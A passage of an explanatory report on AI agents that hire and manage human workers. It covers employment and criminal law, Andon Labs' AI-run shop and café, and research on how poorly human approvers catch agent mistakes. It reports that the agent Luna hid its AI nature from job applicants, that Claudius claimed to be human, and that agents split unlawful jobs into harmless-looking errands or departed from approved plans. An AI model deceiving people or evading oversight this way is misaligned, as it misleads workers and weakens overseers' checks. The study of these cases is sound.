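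A contract doesn't make the tenant an employer, and the platforms try to rule out employment in their terms. Under Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service*, the client is responsible for defining the task and approving the worker, whatever software the client uses to choose. Taskrabbit also denies employing the workers or supervising their work. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, workers are independent contractors, not employees of the requester or Amazon.

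Courts can look past such terms to how the work actually happens. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their fares, routes and access to the app. Courts in Amsterdam and France have since ruled the other way for similar drivers, according to JURIST. A lawyer writing in JURIST argues that the more exactly software prescribes a task, the stronger the case for treating the worker as an employee. If so, the case is weaker when an agent gives a packer a goal and lets her choose the method than when it dictates every movement. A single afternoon's work would still be very different from driving for Uber every day.

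A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by employing people itself, as Andon Labs does for the staff of businesses its AI agents manage.

A worker's employment status matters most when something goes wrong. In *AI is hiring*, Mixon (2026) asks who the employer is if a worker breaks an ankle while photographing warehouse equipment for an agent. In the United States, an employee can normally claim workers' compensation without showing that anyone was at fault. An independent contractor usually has to pay for her own insurance or prove that somebody was negligent, who might be the warehouse owner who left a hole uncovered or the person whose agent read a warning about the hole and still sent her there.

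A contractor who isn't paid can sue the requester for breach of contract, but hardly anyone will go to court over $25. An employee may also have a right to the minimum wage and can often complain to a public authority, which costs much less than suing.

### When no worker sees the whole job

The cleaner knows she is cleaning a flat, but she doesn't need to know who is moving or where to. Withholding such details protects the tenant's privacy. It would also help a criminal, because an agent can divide an unlawful job into errands that each look harmless. JURIST gives the example of a stalker whose agent asks several strangers to report one ordinary fact each about the same person.

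Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, works out who would be guilty in such cases, mainly under English law. A worker who doesn't know she is contributing to a crime is an "innocent agent", and the law treats the person who directed her as the one who committed it. If she suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking, she may be guilty too.

The principle works well when a person has told the agent to commit the crime, but badly when the user asked for something lawful. In one of Krook's examples, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent hires people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user and the developer didn't intend this, and software can't be convicted, so only the hired people might be guilty, if they realised what they were doing.

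Krook considers how liability would fall on the user, the agent, the developer and the worker in five situations. Of the 20 combinations, he finds the party clearly liable in one, possibly liable in ten and not liable in nine. He concludes that there is a gap in responsibility. The count makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine involve the agent, which can't be liable in any situation, and a victim needs only one liable party. But Krook is right that workers are in real danger if nobody can trace the user, because the worker may then be the only person the police can identify, and the police will be under pressure to charge somebody.

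A marketplace could make this kind of splitting harder by checking related tasks together. EpochX already links subtasks to the job they came from, so a reviewer could in principle see them all at once. An agent could avoid this by posting the subtasks on different platforms. Zhu and Cai think filters need to check combinations of harmless-looking steps, which means somebody has to store more information about lawful jobs.

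### The rules in force

The most important new law is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024. It covers platforms that use automated systems to help organise people's paid work. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*, the law presumes that a worker is an employee when the facts indicate control and direction, unless the platform proves otherwise. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans, cites EU institutions' estimate that the directive will protect more than 28 million people.

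Some of its rules apply whether or not the worker is an employee. A platform may not let software alone suspend or close her account. If an automated system helps to decide not to pay her for work she has done, the platform must give her written reasons and review the decision if she asks. That would help a cleaner whose photo an agent had wrongly rejected.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. Some countries clearly missed the deadline, though nobody seems to have published a count.

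- Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow in August. The main Czech rules were due to start on 1 January 2027, a month late.
- Germany had published no draft by 28 September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the government for a bill three days earlier.
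- Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS published *From gig to guarantee*.

Until a country has passed its law, a worker there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Even after that, the directive might not cover the tenant's agent. If the agent finds a cleaner through a marketplace, the marketplace may count as a platform. If the agent emails a cleaner it found in a local advertisement, there may be no platform, although the cleaner gets the same instructions from the same software.

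The United States has no equivalent federal law, and state laws cover only parts of the problem. California and New York require large warehouses to tell employees about their work quotas and forbid quotas that leave no time for breaks. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and discipline and has banned uses that discriminate. In 2025, California's legislature passed a broader bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but the governor vetoed it in October.

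These state laws were written mainly for employees of ordinary companies, and they give little protection to a packer who works for one afternoon as an independent contractor. It is unsettled whether she is a contractor or an employee, and most of these protections also depend on the answer.

### Whether to add new rules

The case for new rules starts with the power of requesters and platforms to write the contract to suit themselves. CMS points out that most platform workers in the EU are formally self-employed, though many follow the platform's rules and have little control over how they work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) says that platforms in many countries refuse to negotiate seriously with unions, and it wants strong national laws. An agent can make this imbalance worse because it can hire hundreds of people in the time a manager would need to interview one.

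There are also good reasons to be careful about strict rules. Treating every hired person as an employee would make little sense for a tenant who needs a cleaner for an hour and has no payroll department. Existing contract law already covers many disputes, and the market is still very small. Strict rules can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. The JURIST commentary describes how its writer tried to sign up from Iran and was told that the platform's bounties weren't available there. It argues that companies often block far more people than sanctions law requires, because a blanket ban is easier than looking at each case.

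The European Trade Union Confederation warns that badly designed national laws could give workers more procedures and "empty rights on paper". Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* describes employers' uncertainty about how each country will apply the new limits on automated monitoring.

Krook wants to extend criminal liability. He would hold users and workers liable without proof of intent for risks that are common knowledge, and he would make developers answer for serious public harm. He rejects punishing agents themselves, because a user could start another copy. Liability without proof of intent is reasonable for a user who gives an agent a credit card and a vague goal, but much harder to justify for a worker who sees one errand and cannot find out what it is for.

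Mehta and Deshkumar make narrower proposals, asking platforms to label automated postings accurately, limit how fast an account can post, and require a person to approve risky tasks. These measures could apply whether or not the worker is an employee. A platform could go further and refuse any posting unless a verified person or company accepts responsibility for pay, safety and the lawfulness of the task. The cleaner wouldn't need to know the tenant's new address, but she would know whom to hold responsible if she wasn't paid. Such a rule would require requesters to prove their identity, which nearly a third of the postings YeckehZaare examined now demand of workers.

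## A shop and a café managed by AI agents

Andon Labs, an AI research company in San Francisco, has put AI agents in charge of a shop and a café. The agents direct the staff, but the company employs the staff itself and guarantees their pay. These are the fullest public cases of agents directing the same people from week to week.

Andon Labs had earlier tried agents on vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives the company's aim as exposing safety problems before they can cause widespread harm. In Project Vend, a trial with the AI company Anthropic, an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic found that Claudius was good at locating suppliers of unusual goods, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But it lost money, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Staff talked it into selling tungsten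 cubes at a loss, and it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. A better model and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks, though the agent was still naive about contracts and impostors. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent behind another machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In these trials, the agents dealt mainly with customers. A shop also needs staff, who depend on the agent for their hours and instructions.

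### Who did what at Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Otherwise Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space, according to the company's launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*.

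Luna then chose the concept, set the prices, found the stock, hired the staff and commissioned a mural, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. It runs the shop by email, phone and security camera. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), published in April, describes attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

| Part of the job | Luna | People |
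|---|---|---|
| Stock | Chose it, ordered it and set prices | Attendants put it on the shelves |
| Customers | Took orders over a wired telephone in the shop | Attendants greeted them |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed and set shifts | Andon Labs employed and paid them |
| Premises | Designed the brand and commissioned the mural | Andon Labs signed the lease, and a muralist painted |

This is close to the division that Wang and colleagues proposed for the house move, but Luna has more authority than the agent in their example. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. In one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed employees' schedules. When a checkout tool broke, it referred the problem to people it calls the Board. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence, but Luna's agrees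 with the lab's account of how the work is divided.

Reports disagree about which of Anthropic's models Luna runs on. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8. The lab may have changed the model after the shop opened. Anthropic has since released models stronger than both.

### Sales, visitors and publicity

By August the shop had made sales but no profit, and Andon Labs said it had never expected one. The stock may be part of the reason. *when an ai agent opens a new store* quotes a New York Times description of empty front windows, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and many candles. SFGate, a local news site, visited in September, and Slashdot headlined its summary of that visit "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

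In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), one of the shop's employees calls the job the easiest he has ever had and describes his AI manager, Luna, as "a damn near non-entity". He is more concerned about Luna's failure to make the shop profitable than about the dismissal of a colleague.

These losses are weak evidence about how well agents manage. New shops often lose money, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager and the same budget. The sales are hard to interpret too, because some visitors come to see the AI. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon Labs, and admits that reporting on it helps the company.

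Andon Labs also makes the shop look more independent than it is by guaranteeing the wages and having its staff remind and correct Luna. Under the cost rule, the staff's time counts as part of the agent's cost. If they spent 40 hours a month on this at $75 an hour, Luna would cost $3,000 a month before computing costs. Nobody seems to have published the actual number of hours.

Individual failures are more informative than the accounts because they often show which information or permission was missing. But most of the details come from Andon Labs, which chooses what to publish, and two businesses are too few to show how common any failure is. Reporters were still covering the shop in December 2026, when KQED interviewed the employees and put questions to Luna for *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026).

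### When the staff could not act without Luna

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Luna had failed to keep the schedule where it would find it again. Working out the schedule was not the difficulty, because a schedule for two or three people is far simpler than the ones in the scheduling tests described earlier. A copy on the wall would have let the employees see who was working even if Luna had lost its own.

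In June, two visitors from the digital psychiatry division of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy something. Customers order by talking to Luna on a blue telephone, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which Luna sent contradictory instructions and payment links that didn't work. The two mugs they eventually received arrived broken.

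The attendant was in the shop with the customers and could easily have taken their money for a mug, but she didn't have permission. The packer's instructions in the house move listed what she could change without asking. A similar rule for the shop might let an attendant take cash for anything under $50 whenever Luna doesn't answer within five minutes. The risk would be small, and the shop could keep selling while Luna was offline.

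Other mistakes were cheaper. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, needed only one, and put the rest up for sale. It also chose a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because it had trouble with the location menu on the review site Yelp. A person would probably have noticed either mistake before confirming the order, but Luna could spend money without anyone checking.

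### Hiring and watching the staff

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna told some applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch post, describes this as a choice Luna made when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring. Luna said the information would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". If Luna was right, the applicants would have cared about the fact it withheld, since people deciding whether to take a job normally want to know who will set their hours and judge their work.

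The incident also shows that Luna's task of filling the jobs conflicted with its task of informing applicants, who had no other source of information. Andon Labs could remove the conflict by writing the disclosure into every advertisement itself, so that Luna would not decide whether to include it.

Luna could also see still images from a security camera in the shop. According to Claw Times, which cites NBC News, Luna saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour and added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, said this felt "dystopian", a remark Moneywise used in its headline *'It feels dystopian'*.

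A still image of somebody holding a phone doesn't show whether she is reading a message from a supplier, or whether there is anything else to do. An attendant could have explained this in a sentence if Luna had asked before changing the rule.

### The dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee, which the company believed no AI manager had done before. The fullest account is by TechFeed, a Japanese site, which summarises an article in The Decoder about the company's post. The order of events below is based on that account and the other reports.

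1. Six days before hiring the worker, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Once he or she was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. By then it had lost track of the handbook.
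3. Staff at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit".
4. Luna found the rule and proposed only a verbal warning. (Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* has it as a formal warning.)
5. The staff told Luna that several formal conversations had already taken place and that the worker had received a written warning. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning and two weeks to improve.
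6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that a person should tell the worker in a conversation.

Besides being late, the worker had bought personal snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

Reports differ on whether Luna had warned the worker before. The Next Web describes months of progressive warnings and extra training, and Ynet News' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* gives a similar account. This fits poorly with an earlier post by the lab, which reported that Luna and the agent at its café had issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also first proposed a verbal warning, which would make little sense after months of stronger ones. But the lab's staff told Luna that a written warning existed. Most likely, the worker had received formal warnings but Luna had not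 been applying the steps in its own policy. The lab's staff may have given the warnings, or Luna may have given them after the earlier post and then lost track of them.

"An AI fired a human" therefore overstates what Luna did. People raised the question, pointed Luna to the rule and supplied the fact that changed its recommendation. They also asked about the worker's "fit" in a way that hinted at an answer. Luna itself only assembled the record and argued from it. Andon Labs acknowledged this, writing that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

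Petersson thinks a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner. That may be right, but the leniency was not necessarily kind. A worwho arrives late eleven times without being warned can reasonably conclude that nobody minds, so dismissal comes as more of a shock than it would have after a warning in the second week. Opening the shop an hour late also causes problems for colleagues and customers.

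Software much simpler than Luna could have applied the rule. A worker who is late for 17 shifts out of 23 will, on average, be late for the third time by about the fourth shift. A program that counted late arrivals could have shown Luna the handbook at that point, in the way that Zhuang and colleagues attach stored information to events. Luna reacted easily to a picture of somebody with a phone because the picture was in front of it, whereas the late arrivals mattered only when they were added up.

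### Would another model have decided differently?

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time. More capable models generally did so more consistently, but GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

Three runs per model are very few. A model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one-in-eight chance of doing so in all three. The replays presumably also included the lab's reminders. If so, they show what a model recommends when asked, but not whether it would have raised the matter itself.

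Petersson warns that companies are training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. So far, though, Luna and the café's agent have seemed too accommodating. They approved all 26 leave requests they received, and Luna agreed to a seven-day working week, which can require extra pay under California law. Andon Labs, as the employer, would have been liable for any breach.

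The search for a replacement went the same way. One applicant had changed jobs often and there were other reasons for concern, but Luna treated the job changes as a sign of broad experience. In all 21 replays across the models, the models recommended hiring the applicant. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed worker's behaviour, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs.

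Luna then failed to reach any of the applicant's references. It arranged a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring the applicant, as it did in 17 of the 21 replays. The lab finally required one confirmed reference, which Luna couldn't get, so the applicant wasn't hired.

The models treated references as important, but most dropped the requirement when it was hard to meet. It would be safer to make references a condition of hiring that the agent cannot waive, like a landlord's deadline in a solver's list of constraints. People would then decide only the exceptions, such as an applicant who has never had a job.

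### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona handles everything from hiring to supplies, while baristas make the drinks. Fortune (2026) adds that when the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, read the applications, held phone interviews and made the offers.

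The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). If that covers about four weeks, its sales were roughly $200 a day. Paying one barista $20 an hour for eight hours would use $160 of that, before coffee and rent. As with the shop, some sales may depend on curiosity. Euronews found that many customers came to see how AI might change everyday jobs.

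Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes the café as run by a chatbot "with a human barista following orders", but the baristas also corrected Mona's mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The staff told Mona they couldn't cook the eggs, and when it suggested the high-speed oven, they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

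Mona also noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, and ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones. Canned tomatoes keep longer, but these were meant for fresh sandwiches, and anyone making the sandwiches would have taken for granted that the tomatoes had to be fresh.

The calculation used to decide when the packer should ring the tenant also applies to an agent about to place an order. Suppose 120 eggs cost $40 and will go to waste if the café can't cook them. Asking a barista takes a minute of her time, which costs about 33 cents at $20 an hour. Mona should then ask unless it is more than 99% sure of the answer. An agent that has never seen the kitchen can rarely be that sure, so it should ask before ordering any new ingredient and store the answer.

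In both cases, the baristas had ordinary knowledge that Mona lacked. They knew what equipment they had and what went into a sandwich, but Mona found out only after spending the money. A person who both stocked the kitchen and worked in it would have known these things before ordering. Separating the ordering from the physical work made Mona depend on the baristas for this information.

The baristas eventually displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". The shelf was a good record of Mona's planning mistakes, but listing the café's equipment in Mona's ordering instructions would have done more to prevent another delivery of eggs.

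## User, approver or worker: which model of the person fits

The agent Mona had no record of what the café's baristas knew about their own kitchen, so it ordered eggs that nobody there could cook. An agent records different things about people depending on the role its designer had in mind for them.

Suppose three designers each build an agent that plans house moves. The first thinks of people as end users, so her agent stores preferences, such as a careful crew and a finish before dinner. The second thinks of them as final approvers, so his agent shows a finished plan with "yes" and "no" buttons. The third thinks of them as intermediate workers, so her agent needs a longer record of each person's skills, location, working hours, fatigue, pay and usual reply time, as well as what they know that the plan lacks and whether they have agreed to do the step.

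In the original plan for the move, packing starts at 8:00 and takes three hours, and the crew has the lift from 11:00 to 13:00. The plan meets all the tenant's preferences and she has approved it, but it can still fail if the agent has no information about the people who will do the work.

| What the agent doesn't know | What it plans | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | The two movers who are free carry the piano | Neither has ever moved one |
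| Location | The packer starts at 8:00 | Her first bus arrives at 8:40, so loading can't end before 13:10 |
| Working hours | She stays to rebuild the beds at 14:30 | She has to collect her son at 14:00 |
| Fatigue | She packs as fast at 10:30 as at 8:30 | She finishes late |
| Pay | The crew waits for a late van at no charge | The crew leaves for a paid job |
| Delay | A mover answers a question within a minute | He is carrying a washing machine and answers after 20 |
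| Her own information | The sofa goes down the stairs | She knew about the banister, but nobody asked |
| The right to refuse | Three named movers arrive | One has declined |

The tenant couldn't have prevented most of these problems by reading the plan more carefully, because she doesn't know when the packer's bus arrives either.

Fatigue can matter even in one morning. Suppose the packer fills 12 boxes in her first hour, then 10% fewer each hour than the hour before. An agent that assumes a constant speed predicts 36 boxes by 11:00. She finishes the 36th at about 11:24, so loading ends at 12:54, six minutes before the crew loses the lift.

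Refusals matter more as the crew grows. If each of three movers accepts a job 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three accept only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). If the agent asks a fourth mover, the chance that at least three accept rises to 82%, but an agent that treats people as always available has no reason to do this.

The agent can learn most of this without sensors or a long questionnaire. Before it confirms the plan, it can ask the packer whether she can start at 8:00, how long the kitchen will take and when she has to leave.

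### How well people catch mistakes by approving

Many companies already rely on the approver model. *Measuring Agents in Production* covered 86 agent systems in use, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites its finding that 74% of them rely mainly on people to evaluate the results. This arrangement is safe only if the people checking the results notice mistakes.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and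 about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check had let through, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with its automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, a refusal rate of 5% among tired testers is too low to rely on.

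People did better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went further, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most participants let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. Excluding that action, the approval rate was 32%.

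Asking less often did not help. For another group, a language model handled eight harmless actions itself and referred the other ten to the participants, who approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Yan recruited some of this group later, so assignment to the groups was not fully random, but the participants clearly decided very little in advance.

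Mistakes are harder to catch when the result looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python an agent that wrote short programs for them. Some programs had a defect that passed the automatic checks, and participants knew that those checks covered only the basics. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking approvers how sure they were would not have identified most of the bad approvals.

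A visible failure made the participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

Over months, reviewers may also become less strict. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same months. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no direct measure of its quality.

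A clearer display does not necessarily help people judge an agent's work more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied a web agent from Microsoft. When people used it to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

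Sometimes the approver can't see the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. For instance, a tenant might approve giving a cleaner the door code, and the next day approve posting publicly that she is away until Sunday. Each request looks harmless, but together they could help a burglar.

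An agent may also do something other than what the person approved. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected. In about one in nine of those reports, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. This share doesn't show how often agents do so, since people post about what annoys them.

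Mittal and colleagues also had 73 experienced users rate 23 kinds of failure. The users generally expected the most serious kinds to be the hardest to notice. They rated needless questions from an agent among the least serious, at 1.9 out of 5. The results from Claude Code suggest that this rating is too low, because a person who has answered 50 needless questions is less likely to read the one that matters.

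### Where a person still has to approve

Approval can catch mistakes or give permission. The evidence so far is about catching mistakes. A tenant who would never spot a wrong account number still has to agree before an agent pays her deposit, because the money is hers. She also has to agree before it lets a stranger into her flat or gives up her right to cancel. An automated check may be better at detecting a dangerous payment, but it can't consent for her.

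Approval is also worth having when an action is serious and nobody can undo it. The software professionals in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) considered whether an action fitted the task they had in mind, what could go wrong and whether they could reverse it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The agent should ask the person to approve a plan rather than each small action. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. This suggests that they read the plans, though it doesn't prove that they rejected the right ones. For the move, the agent could ask, "The move costs $640, the landlord gets the keys at 15:00, and the van deposit of $100 is not refundable. Shall I book it?" If it instead asked thirty separate questions about emails and phone calls, the person would probably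 approve each one quickly.

A company that employs approvers can do more to keep them attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks, dropping output targets, choosing approvers who don't benefit from approving, and inserting known errors to see whether they notice. If a moving company hides 20 faulty plans among a dispatcher's normal work and she stops five, it knows that she catches roughly a quarter of such faults.

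Telling people how they did may help too. After participants in the Python study saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the increase.

Even an attentive approver sees only what the agent displays. Doing the step gives a worker information that approving it would not. For example, a mover finds out that a sofa doesn't fit when it gets stuck. But doing the step doesn't reveal every mistake, since a packer can wrap a microwave without learning that it belongs to the landlord.

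### An agent that calls on people

Results from having people check AI were disappointing even before agents. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if a person is right 80% of the time and an AI system 90%, a combination that is right 85% of the time does better than the person but worse than the AI. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues misreport the result as teams doing worse than either alone, a much stronger claim.

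Combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments used older systems, most of which gave advice instead of carrying out a job, so the average result can't be applied directly to agents. But the pattern still raises the question of whether a person should be in charge of a task that the AI does better.

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, reversed the usual arrangement. Normally a person leads and uses AI as a tool. In their system, published in February 2026, an agent leads, splits the job into steps and calls on a person as it would call on a piece of software. Each person first fills in a questionnaire, which gives the agent a profile to consult. The agent then has three grounds for calling on her:

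- **Capability**: the step needs something she does better, such as creative work, a complex judgement or handling objects.
- **Information**: she knows something the agent can't find out, such as her own preferences or a fact from her profession.
- **Authority**: somebody has to give permission or take responsibility.

In the house move, the agent would ask a mover to carry the wardrobe (capability), the packer to check whether the lobby is free (information), and the tenant to approve a second cleaner (authority).

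Tang and colleagues tested the system with 32 people aged 21 to 35. Sixteen planned trips that had to meet a budget and other constraints, and sixteen wrote story outlines. Each person did two versions of the task, 15 minutes each. The agent led one, and the person led the other in an ordinary chat with the same tools. Half the participants started with the agent-led version and half with the chat. Both systems used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

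| Result | Person leads | Agent leads |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Quality of stories, scored by a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Comparisons won when people judged the stories | 37.1% | 61.1% |
| Mental effort in story writing (lower is easier) | 87.9 | 70.6 |

A program checked the travel plans against the constraints, so the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The workload results are weaker. Reported mental effort fell by about 20% in story writing, but the fall in travel planning was not statistically significant. Tang and colleagues state in their introduction that workload fell where AI has the advantage, yet they chose travel planning to represent that case. Participants did find the agent-led system less burdensome to use in both tasks. Tang and colleagues mostly report only significant results, so it is hard to tell how many other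 measures showed no difference.

The gain probably came from the agent keeping track of the constraints and asking about preferences when a choice depended on them. One participant complained that leading the ordinary system meant a "management burden". But the agent-led system also had instructions on how to guide and encourage people, and a profile of each participant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of putting the agent in charge from the effect of asking better questions.

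The experiment is also weak evidence about workers. Each participant was a user planning a trip or a story to suit themselves, and was paid about $21 for taking part, not for each step. Participants did no physical work and stayed at their computers throughout, so the agent never had to find someone, wait for them to travel or replace them when they were tired. The experiment supports letting an agent lead and ask its user good questions, but it doesn't show that the same agent could run a moving crew.

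The profile would need more entries to describe a worker. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that people can be slow, refuse or negotiate, but the profile covers only capability, information and authority, leaving out pay, working hours and travel. An agent using it could establish that a mover is able to carry a wardrobe and still plan for him to do it at midnight without pay.

### Is it a job, or a request for help?

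In their September 2026 survey of agents, Zhu and Cai argue that an agent that asks a person for a password, a decision or physical help is escalating a problem it can't solve rather than delegating a job. They found no general standard for recruiting people, paying them, setting priorities and checking their work across organisations.

Treating the person as someone who answers the agent's questions fits many exchanges. When the agent asks the packer for a photo of the lobby, the agent is still responsible for solving the problem and needs only a minute of her time. A cleaner who takes on the old flat is responsible for the job. She decides how to do it, spends two hours on it and expects to be paid, and the key handover has to wait until she finishes. If the agent records her work as a question awaiting an answer, it has nowhere to enter her hours or pay.

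Zhu and Cai accept much of this for paid work, which they say raises further problems of consent, compensation and disputes. Apart from RentAHuman, the systems they discuss mostly ask people for answers and approvals, so escalation may well be the more common case today. That is a reason to use the worker model only where it applies. The cleaner is still doing a job, even though the lack of a general standard shows that the tools are immature.

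Another objection is that calling people tools may hide their interests, such as not wanting to work late, because tools have no interests for a designer to consider. Tang and colleagues reply that the word means "a coordination abstraction, not a reduction of human authority or responsibility". They add that they judge the system by how useful and satisfying people find it, so it still serves people.

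The reply works for their participants, who were judging help with their own trips and stories, but it works less well for a packer. If the company measures success by the tenant's satisfaction, a plan that leaves the packer no time for lunch can get a perfect score. Her interests have to count separately, for instance through a limit on hours that the agent can't exceed.

Software can call on a person as it would a tool and still let the person refuse. When an agent asks someone for information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), she can accept, reject or cancel the request. A similar choice for paid steps would be simple to build, but it would mean little if she could lose future work by refusing, as the Uber and Lyft drivers could.

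Calling people "workers" prompts a designer to ask about their hours, pay and safety, and whether worker protection law applies. But the word doesn't protect anyone by itself. Luna's staff were employees, and Luna still lost track of the rules that led to the dismissal.

Even with all three models, the agent can overlook people who have no role in the job. Zhu and Cai distinguish people who delegate work to an agent, people who operate it, and people who only live with the consequences. In the move, a downstairs neighbour in a wheelchair gives no instructions, approves nothing and carries nothing, but boxes in the lobby could trap her in the building. The agent should treat a clear path through the lobby as a constraint, even though nobody on its list of people asked for one.

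### What people want to keep

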